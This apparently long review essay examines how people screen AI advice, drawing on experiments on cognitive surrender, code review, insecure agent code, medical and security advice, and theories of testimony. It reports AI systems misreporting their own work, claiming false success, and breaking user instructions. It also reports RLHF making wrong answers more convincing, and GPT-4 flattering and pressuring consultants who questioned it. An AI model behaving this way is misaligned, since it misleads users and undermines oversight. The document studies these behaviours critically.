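Before chatbots became common, researchers had already found that people react strongly to machine errors. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. Their participants could stake a bonus on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This was true even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

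In 2018, however, the same three researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation, the opposite of aversion. Jones and colleagues summarise the field by saying that people trust computers too little in some circumstances and too much in others.

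The findings conflict partly because participants had seen different things. Those in the 2015 experiments who avoided the model had watched it fail, while Logg's participants mostly saw only a label. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection may also contribute, because it makes people too pessimistic after an error that looks easy to avoid and too optimistic after an impressive success.

The two groups of researchers also measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people which forecaster they wanted to use, while Logg and colleagues mostly measured how far advice moved people's estimates.

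### Consulting an adviser again

That difference suggests a hypothesis that could reconcile this section's results. Errors may affect whether people consult an adviser again more than they affect how much its next message influences them. Someone who has seen a chatbot give a ridiculous answer may not want to open it again, but if its next answer appears on the screen anyway and looks sensible, it may influence them as much as it would have without the earlier error.

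Study 2 by Landes and colleagues fits this hypothesis, since the useless answers lowered people's trust in AdviceAI without detectably weakening its next message. The parenting study fits it too, since strange errors made people less likely to choose the chatbot. Other research links beliefs about accuracy to the choice of adviser. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were much more likely to let it make a decision for them, although this is a correlation. In the nine experiments of *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people who received feedback overwhelmingly chose accurate advisers over agreeable ones, while the preferences of people without feedback varied widely.

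But the hypothesis can't be true of all advice. Students in Experiments 1 and 3 by Jones and colleagues had no choice about whether to talk to the LLM, yet its next argument persuaded them much less after they learned that it had been wrong four times. Accuracy also affected how much advice moved people in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments. So past errors may leave the next message's influence intact only when readers think they can judge that message for themselves, as they could with the laptop advice.

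The two studies may not conflict at all. The fall from 49% to 39% in the parenting study is a relative drop of about a fifth, and Study 2's results are only just compatible with useless advice reducing AdviceAI's influence by the same proportion. The studies also made different comparisons, since the parents saw either strange or reasonable errors, while AdviceAI's users saw either useless or useful answers.

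A direct test would measure, in the same people, whether they ask for advice and how much weight they give it. After seeing an adviser's good or bad record, participants would choose whether to consult that adviser or another source on the next question. The experimenters would then show the adviser's advice to a random half of them, whatever they had chosen. If only those who asked for the advice saw it, the sample would consist of people who still trusted the adviser, and the results would understate how much a bad record reduces the adviser's influence. The hypothesis predicts that a bad record would reduce requests by a larger proportion than it reduces the weight given to the advice by everyone who saw it. Half of the final questions could be like the laptop dilemma and half like the physics problems, to test whether this difference appears only when people can judge the advice for themselves.

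## How much wrong advice gets past a check for obvious wrongness?

A check for obvious wrongness lets through every answer that gives no clear reason to reject it, so its value depends on how many wrong answers look wrong.

### The filter in numbers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. If 15 of the 20 wrong answers look absurd, a reader who rejects those accepts 85 answers, and 94% of them are right. If only 5 of the wrong answers look absurd, the reader accepts 95, and 84% are right. Three times as many errors get through in the second case, even though the AI is just as accurate and the reader checks just as carefully.

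Real readers also reject some right answers, so the general formula needs two acceptance rates:

share of accepted answers that are right = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of its right answers that the reader accepts, and w is the share of its wrong answers that the reader accepts. If r and w are equal, filtering leaves accuracy unchanged at a.

Readers can therefore accept more errors from a better AI. Suppose a newer model gets 90 of 100 answers right, but only 2 of its 10 errors look absurd. Its readers unknowingly accept 8 wrong answers, compared with 5 in the first example, and 92% of the answers they accept are right, down from 94%. They may still prefer the newer model, because it gives them ten more right answers and they have only 2 rejected answers to replace instead of 15.

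### Which errors people notice

Some kinds of error are much easier to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was or was not morally acceptable. The researchers had added an error to many of the explanations and asked people whether the reasoning contained one. People flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also flagged 16% of the explanations that had no error.

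Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 are sound and people reject the ones they flag. About 92% of the accepted explanations will be sound if the other 20 all contain contradictions, compared with about 85% if they all leave out a step. Park and colleagues also examined unaltered explanations from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common fault. Some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, though, so readers who did not flag them weren't necessarily careless.

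Outside an experiment, nobody asks readers whether an explanation contains an error, so they probably notice fewer errors. People who missed an error in this study trusted the AI about as much (3.1 out of 7) as people who had read an error-free explanation (3.2).

People also flagged fewer explanations when the wording was confident (41%) than when it was hedged (50%). These averages appear to include the faultless explanations, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

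*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller and mostly qualitative study, had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written wrong answers pass. But the tasks and the rating forms both changed between rounds, so fluency may not be why those answers passed.

### Tempting answers from a chatbot

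The acceptance rates in the formula can be measured directly if researchers control when the AI is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School did this in three experiments on what they call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question from the original test is about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

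In Study 1, 121 of the 359 participants answered alone. The other 238 could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each question. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. The choice was random, so about half of its answers were wrong.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. If an AI gave 100 answers and 80 were right, a person who followed answers at these rates would accept about 74 right answers and 16 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers would be right, only 2 percentage points above the AI's own accuracy. The person would reject about 10 answers, and about 6 of those would be right.

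The table applies the same calculation to all three experiments. In Study 2, some people had 30 seconds per question. In Study 3, some people earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery with each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Accepted answers that would be right, with an AI that is right 80% of the time |
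|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 80% | 82% |
| 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 81% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 67% | 72% | 79% |
| 3, no incentives or feedback | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| 3, incentives and feedback | 92% | 58% | 86% |

Only incentives and feedback together made people noticeably better at screening advice. With the 30-second limit, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, although the limit's effect on this difference was not statistically significant.

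People also did not seem to doubt the errors they let through. In Study 1, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. In Study 3, people rated their confidence after each question, and their ratings did not differ detectably between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

### Followed, or reached independently?

The 80% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The planted answer was the mistake people tend to make anyway, and participants without AI got only 46% of the questions right. Someone who concludes that the ball costs 10 cents, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer counts as having followed wrong advice.

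When the AI was set to be wrong, people with access to it got 31.5% of the questions right, about 14 percentage points fewer than people without it. That average includes questions for which people didn't open the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions for which they did. So roughly a third of the wrong answers people followed replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given, and most of the rest confirmed an error they would have made anyway.

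This also weakens the claim that people surrendered. Shaw and Nave infer a lack of scrutiny from people giving the AI's wrong answer, but someone who thought about the question and made the usual mistake would give the same answer. A check for obvious wrongness works least well on these errors, because advice that matches the reader's own mistake seems to confirm it.

Incentives and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 20% to 42%, which Shaw and Nave take as evidence of reduced surrender. But each participant also answered one question without AI, and incentives and feedback raised accuracy on that question from 42% to 64%. When the AI was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 points without incentives and feedback and by about 19 points with them. That increase could easily be chance, but there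 is no sign that wrong advice did less harm. People did screen the advice better, but this seems to be mainly because they solved more of the problems themselves, rather than because they became suspicious of the AI. The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

### Who resisted

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a wrong answer instead of correcting it. A score one standard deviation higher on the trust scale multiplied the odds by about 4. Participants filled in the trust scale after the questions, so relying on the chatbot may have raised their trust in it. People who did better on a two-minute intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were more likely to correct the AI. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking hard were only slightly harder to persuade.

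Other participants avoided the chatbot's errors by rarely or never asking it, but they also missed its right answers. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants used it at most once, and they were about as accurate as people are without AI. Those in this group with no time limit got 51.5% right. Regular users got 80% right when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong, so their average was almost the same. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, regular users would have averaged about 68%.

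### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an AI's answer can also decline to give one themselves. In the five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would have to make something up.

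Unlike the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments, this one wasn't told to give wrong answers, and most of its errors looked normal. In different answers, it said the white and red uniform was blue, yellow with black trim, or white with dark blue trim. It also said that Asenath in *Joseph: King of Dreams* has a monkey, a falcon or a dove, when she has a cat. Someone who hadn't seen the films, or had forgotten the details, would notice almost nothing wrong.

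The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that access to AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, reduced accuracy from 27% to 9% and raised confidence from 30% to 76%. All three results match the paper, but they come from different comparisons. The fall from 44% to 3% is from Study 1b and is the largest in the five experiments. The accuracy figures combine the groups in the later studies that had no money at stake. Only Study 2 measured confidence, and in that study "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. The table gives the results for each study. Where money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

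| Study | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

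In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the other studies, people had to ask for it, and when no money was at stake, they asked on more than five of the six questions on average.

The low scores suggest that most people copied the AI. From Study 1b onwards, the researchers used three prepared AI answers per question, or 18 in all. One of these would count as right, because it says the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, which the marking key accepts. Someone who copied every answer would score about 6% on average, or 11% if they shortened "white with dark blue trim" to "white", which the key also accepts. People who had the AI and no money at stake scored between 7% and 11%.

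The fall in "I don't know" answers is harder to interpret. When nothing is at stake, people may decline to answer because they can't be bothered to guess, and they might copy an AI's answer without believing it. But the high confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest that many did believe it. Money should also have discouraged idle copying, because under the payment rule people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 3, people with AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent without it.

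When no money was at stake, the advice lowered the share of right answers by 17 to 20 percentage points. Some people must therefore have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. If people had consulted the AI only when they had no idea, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones.

### How far do these results apply to ordinary use?

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than current models are on most questions. That affects how many errors people see, but not necessarily what share of them they catch. If an AI were right 98% of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, about 98.3% of the accepted answers would be right. Almost all of that accuracy would come from the AI, because people would still accept four out of five of its errors. They could accept an even larger share, since people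 tend to check automated aids less closely as they come to trust them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, that would often be sensible, given how reliable the source is.

The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Each question in one set had a tempting wrong answer, and the other set covered details that the AI was unlikely to know and readers were unlikely to remember. People would spot an error at once on many everyday questions, so neither the 80% figure nor the near-total copying of film answers can be used to estimate how much wrong advice people accept in general. Planted errors may also be harder to spot than a model's honest mistakes.

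The harm to accuracy is better established because the evidence comes from randomised comparisons with people who answered the same questions without AI, so wrong advice clearly replaced right answers on these questions. How often this happens with other questions depends on how often an AI's errors match what people already think or concern things they don't know.

Better models will make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones may look more convincing. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their questions. The models were often right, but all three failed to identify the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a 2008 Toyota Aygo. One of Step 3.5 Flash's wrong answers had included the false claim that Monica Bellucci played the part, which anyone who knew the film could recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a 2016 Toyota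 Auris and cited an online database of cars in films. One example can't establish a trend, but a reader would have much less reason to doubt Claude's answer.

Following the AI may also have been reasonable given what participants knew. Most had probably used chatbots that were usually right, and nobody told them this one was not. Even in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, where half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% without it. At the rates in that study, access would have improved accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would have scored about 63%, but they would have scored 80% by copying its answer to every question.

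This defence is weaker for the people in Study 3 who learned after each question whether they had been right. They answered 64% of questions correctly without AI, so on average they were more reliable than a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They still followed 58% of its wrong answers when they opened the chat. But with only seven questions, they had little chance to learn how often it was wrong, and they may have opened the chat mostly when they were stuck.

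## Do people check AI-written code and professional work in the same way?

In most of the experiments so far, people could only read the AI's advice and think about it. Someone who asks an AI for a program can also test it by running it. Landes and colleagues compared the light checking of moral advice to the way people skim AI-written code, but they did not test this comparison. Other researchers have watched programmers and other professionals use AI.

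### Watching programmers work

Programmers often check AI code carefully, at least when they know the subject. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work for 45 minutes each, on tasks they chose themselves, with AI agents that can edit files and run commands on their own. Nine worked in areas they knew and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent write the code and mainly watched its decisions and what the program did. They still stepped in at times, for example by refusing to let the agent install extra software. The thirteenth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the existing program. All of them may have been more careful than usual because researchers were watching.

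Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, saw much less code reading when ten experienced developers added features to an unfamiliar golf app of about 67,000 lines. The developers used GitHub Copilot with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for up to two and a quarter hours. Four passed many of the automated tests and explained their solutions well, yet spent only 1.5% of the session viewing source code. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent work and checked the running app more than the others did. Another developer passed 112 of the 136 tests but scored zero for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

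The experiment encouraged people to rely on tests, because they had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next. The 1.5% figure also excludes time spent reviewing the agent's proposed changes, which the researchers counted separately. Still, the four successful developers show that people can learn a lot about a program by using it.

*Vibe coding* (2025) describes the closest match to a check for obvious wrongness. It analysed recordings of people who programmed mainly by talking to an AI. They skimmed the code, jumping from point to point in what the paper calls "impressionistic scanning", and paid close attention to the colours that mark added and deleted lines. They also ran the program, so skimming was only part of the check.

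Programmers don't seem to scan code less carefully when it is labelled as AI-written. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional AI tool and varied which participants saw the labels. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when it was complex. The length of their eye movements, the researchers' measure of thoroughness, did not change. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many participants found, so the extra time may not have helped.

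### Records of real projects

Laboratory sessions are short, and participants know they are being watched. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The rate was about the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept, so these users were evidently not accepting whatever the agent first gave them.

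But people can only object to errors they notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier version of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 cases in which an agent had visibly gone wrong. In 38% of these cases it had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the user wanted. In one example, an agent was asked for a small change to a database and produced a whole procedure for migrating it. Faulty code accounted for only 18%. (A case could count in more than one category.)

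Tang and colleagues counted only problems that users complained about in the chat, which leaves out errors that users missed or quietly fixed themselves. Users know what they asked for, so they can spot a broken instruction without reading much code. The counts therefore don't show that agents write faulty code less often than they break instructions.

Records of finished work are also hard to interpret. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that developers accepted an average of 74.1% of agents' contributions to projects without modification. They may have accepted the code without checking it, or read it carefully and found nothing to change.

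### What programmers say they do

Surveys cover more people but rely on respondents' memory and honesty. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Many more (73%) said they ran the code and checked its output, while 27% used unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program. All but one had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported this less often (a correlation of −0.53), though the survey can't show that careful reading was the reason.

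Scientists who program seem to have similar habits. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted their written accounts of how they checked AI code. About 53% described running it, 19% described reading it and 3% mentioned unit tests. These figures probably understate how much people checked, because someone who both read and ran the code may have mentioned only one.

Programmers can also review an agent's code carefully but approve its actions without looking closely. Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command or open a file, and these actions can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without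 looking closely.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than others did. Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and get tired of approving requests.

### What running the code misses

A quick look followed by a test run is a good way to catch a program that crashes or does the wrong thing, but a poor way to find out whether it also does something it shouldn't. For example, a shop's search box may return the right products for every ordinary search, so the owner could use it every day without noticing that it also lets an attacker type in a database command and download the customers' addresses.

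The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six AI agents on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security flaws. The instructions didn't mention security. The agents produced working code for between 74% and 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at 25%. This means that roughly two-thirds or more of each agent's working programs were insecure. The share would probably be lower in ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks in which people had already made a security mistake.

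Programmers often fail to look for security flaws in AI-written code. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code. Yet none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two caught security problems without a reminder.

AI may not be the main reason people fail to notice that their code is insecure. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared people who programmed with and without Copilot on two security tasks. Nobody in either group produced a fully secure solution, although they knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Only a few recognised that their code was insecure, and Copilot had no significant effect on how secure people thought their code was. But an earlier experiment by Perry and colleagues, reviewed in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026),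 found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

In real projects, heavy use of agents is also linked to more security problems. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on the code that users kept and found about one new flaw per 2,100 lines when the agent had written nearly everything, compared with one per 8,300 lines when people had written all the code. When people and agents shared the work, the rate was close to that for people alone. People may catch flaws when they are involved, but they may also give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves.

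Maintenance faults can also stay hidden because the code works until someone has to change it. Suppose a shop's program applies the same discount rule in five places. It works until the shop changes the rule and someone updates only four of them. A test written before the change would not have found anything wrong, and the developer whose code passed 112 tests without their looking at any files would have trouble finding the fifth place.

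### Wrong programs that look right

Training can also make errors harder to spot. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. The training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators thought of.

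Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. If hurried people decide which answers earn a reward, a model can do better by being right or by avoiding only the mistakes they notice. Checking for obvious errors can therefore become less useful once developers use that check to train models.

Newer training methods partly avoid this problem by rewarding code that passes automatic tests rather than code that impresses a reader. But they don't reward security or tidiness unless the tests cover them. Agents now also report on their own work, which gives users something else to check. In 23% of the cases that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by wrongly claiming success. Visible problems became less common overall between 2024 and 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

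### Security advice that people distrust but follow

People who are not programmers face a similar problem when they ask a chatbot how to set up a computer. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people without professional security experience to prepare a work laptop with a chatbot's help. Participants had to choose a password and set up the firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock. The task order varied, and for the last two tasks the researchers secretly switched to a chatbot trained to give harmful advice. For example, it recommended passwords of three or four letters and said that two antivirus programs were safer than one.

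Participants followed the harmful advice in 16 of the 30 tasks that included it. (The paper also says that eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some, which would make 20 tasks.) They were most suspicious of the advice about screen locks and encryption, where they could see for themselves why an unlocked laptop might be a risk. The advice about antivirus software fooled more people because adding a second program sounds sensible, though two antivirus programs can interfere with each other.

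Some people followed advice they distrusted. One participant set up the firewall as instructed despite having "little confidence" that the instructions were correct, and another opened two risky firewall ports despite saying they would not trust a chatbot with such a task.

In the laptop sale in Landes and colleagues' study, anyone who rejected the advice could keep their first answer, but someone who rejects firewall instructions and knows no others still has no working firewall. The firewall experiment left people even fewer alternatives by cutting off the internet and telling them to complete each task based on the chatbot's advice. They also weren't using their own computers. So the 16 out of 30 probably overstates how often people would follow such advice at home.

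The supposedly good chatbot also made things up. It told some participants that they could run two antivirus programs if one was only for manual scans, and others that a screen lock could wait 30 minutes. The researchers noticed these errors only when they read the logs. They report that participants did not question the invented advice at all, which slightly overstates the result, because one participant called a suggested 45-minute delay absurd and ignored it.

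Participants were much better at noticing wrong directions. If the chatbot told them to click a button that wasn't there, they trusted it less. Correct directions made them trust it more, even when they led to a harmful setting. One person's trust rose from 2 to 3 out of 5 after the chatbot advised turning off the screen lock, apparently because it had correctly explained where to find the setting. People could test the directions within seconds, and they seem to have treated the result as evidence about the security advice, which they couldn't test.

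### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Professionals can also check advice by questioning the AI. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants asked for clarification, asked for reasons or pointed out problems.

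GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and information to support its answer. If the consultants pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. It told one user it was sorry for the confusion, but that they did not seem to have provided any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

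Some of this has an ordinary explanation, since a consultant who asks GPT-4 to justify its answer is asking for more supporting arguments. The researchers didn't randomly assign who pushed back or how hard, so the more intense replies may partly reflect harder questions. Knowing which tactics GPT-4 used also doesn't tell us how often they worked.

A 2023 experiment by several of the same researchers gives a better idea of the harm. It also involved BCG consultants and a business case that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants with access to GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. This shows that access to misleading AI advice did harm, but not that the AI's replies to challenges were the cause.

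Other models may respond to challenges differently. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 often conceded the point about the sourdough jar. An adviser that gives in easily is not much help for checking an answer either, because it may also abandon a correct one.

The consultants' checks were weak mainly because they relied on GPT-4 to check its own advice. If it had misinterpreted the company's figures, its explanation could repeat the error. Recalculating the figures in a spreadsheet would have provided an independent check.

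Programmers can make the same mistake. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, the two groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time running tests themselves. One of those groups contained only one person, so the pattern is only suggestive. A coding agent can at least run the code it is asked to verify, whereas GPT-4 could defend its recommendation without testing anything.

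### Medical answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Some answers were written by doctors on an online health platform. The rest were written by an LLM, and physicians had sorted these into more and less accurate groups. Participants could not reliably tell which answers came from AI. They rated the more accurate AI answers highest, but found the less accurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the advice in these less accurate answers.

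These people only said what they would do, and someone who was really ill might ask a doctor first. But many minor illnesses get better by themselves, so a real patient who follows useless advice may recover and conclude that it worked. The patient may learn little about the advice from recovering, whereas a programmer whose program crashes knows that something is wrong with the code.

### Polished work in ordinary chats

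*The AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used automatic classifiers to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 of people's longer everyday conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of these conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code.

In those conversations, people gave Claude more guidance. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the result over several turns. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

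People may have questioned less because the result looked finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less for a web page design than for a legal analysis, and that users may have tested an app or shown a document to a colleague outside the chat. Outside testing seems especially plausible for code, since running it is the check that programmers most often report. People may check documents and emails only lightly, as Landes and colleagues describe, but these figures combine both with code.

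### What feedback makes visible

Programmers check AI code somewhat differently from how people checked the moral advice. They may scan it just as quickly, but most then run it, and many send it back with corrections. The two kinds of checking are more alike for security and maintenance, because a program can look fine and work well while having serious flaws in both.

In all these domains, people seem best at catching errors that cause visible failures. That could become a problem if seeing the AI succeed at one thing makes them trust it on others. The chatbot in the study by Lit and colleagues gained trust by giving correct directions to a harmful setting. People might similarly trust a coding agent's programs to be secure just because they always run, although none of these studies tested that.

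No study has compared the same people across several of these domains. The participants also ranged from professional programmers to people who had never configured a firewall, so the table is a rough guide. The times in it are estimates, not measurements.

| Domain | What an obvious error looks like | Does reality correct it? | How soon? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: does it work? | The program crashes or ignores an instruction | Yes, when someone runs it | Seconds to days | Mostly ran it and often sent it back, but varied in how much they read |
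| Code: is it secure? | A password is written in plain sight | Only if someone tests or attacks it | Months, years or never | Rarely raised security first and missed most flaws |
| Code: can others maintain it? | The same rule appears in many places | Yes, when someone has to change it | Weeks to years | One developer passed most tests without understanding the solution |
| Computer settings | A button is missing, or a password has three letters | At once for directions, but often only after an attack for security | Seconds, or possibly never | Noticed wrong directions, but followed harmful advice in about half of tasks |
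| Consulting | The figures don't match the company's data | Sometimes, but many other things affect the outcome | Months to years | Questioned GPT-4, which defended its answer |
| Medicine | The advice is plainly dangerous | Sometimes, but many illnesses improve anyway | Hours to years | Rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers |
| Documents and apps made in chats | A section is missing or a button does nothing | Quickly for an app, less reliably for a document | Seconds to months | Gave more instructions but questioned the reasoning slightly less |
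| Everyday moral advice | The reasons involve fortune-telling squirrels | Rarely, because nobody announces the right answer | Possibly never | Rejected absurd reasons, but good reasons had no clear advantage over filler |

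## Is it reasonable to accept advice that merely seems good enough?

Someone who asks a stranger for directions usually follows them without checking whether the stranger knows the area. Philosophers call this relying on testimony, which means believing something because someone else said it. Their theories of when this is reasonable were written for human speakers, but they can also help us judge whether it is reasonable to reject a chatbot's absurd advice yet ignore its bad record.

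### Three theories of testimony

The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed one of the more permissive theories, the Acceptance Principle, in 1993. Under this principle, people may believe any intelligible claim that someone presents as true, unless they have a stronger reason not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that this applies even when the speaker is a habitual liar, as long as the listener has no reason to suspect it.

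Burge's principle sounds similar to "seems good enough", except that the reason for doubt can come from outside the message. People who have just seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance have a reason to doubt its next answer, however sensible it looks. The students who never learned that their LLM was always wrong had much less reason for doubt, so accepting its answers would be largely excusable under the principle.

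In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) rejects any general right to believe what one is told, calling it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that listeners should keep monitoring a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, although they may do much of this unconsciously. If they see no such signs, they may assume the speaker is sincere, but they may assume competence only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, they need to know something about the speaker's abilities.

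By this standard, AdviceAI's users needed to do more than notice absurd reasons. They also needed grounds for thinking it competent to advise on promises, and its record suggested that it wasn't. Fricker allows that a speaker who is notoriously wrong about many things can be reliable about others. But one of AdviceAI's three useless answers was about an everyday dilemma much like the final one, so its users had little reason to think that its errors were limited to other subjects.

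The strictest of the three theories goes back to David Hume, who argued in the 18th century that we trust testimony only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the modern versions, which require listeners to have positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable. A speaker's track record is an obvious source of such reasons, so someone who ignores a bad one ignores some of the best evidence available.

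Each approach has awkward cases. Suppose that aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, saying that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Believing this seems rash even though nothing suggests it is false, which is a problem for permissive theories. Strict theories have trouble with three-year-olds, who surely learn from their parents but can't have confirmed that they are reliable. A new user's first chatbot is a little like the aliens' notebook. But most people have seen chatbots give many correct answers, which is the kind of evidence Hume wanted.

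The theories disagree about advisers with no known record, but none of them justifies ignoring a record known to be bad. People could defend themselves by saying that they judged AdviceAI's reasons and did not rely on its word at all, but this defence fails if Landes and colleagues are right that people deferred.

Another objection to monitoring is practical. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) argues from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers do no better than people who trust them blindly. An absurd reason is much easier to spot than a lie. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, screening would have raised the accuracy of the answers people accepted only from 80% to 82%, so Michaelian's doubt partly applies here too.

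### What a check is worth

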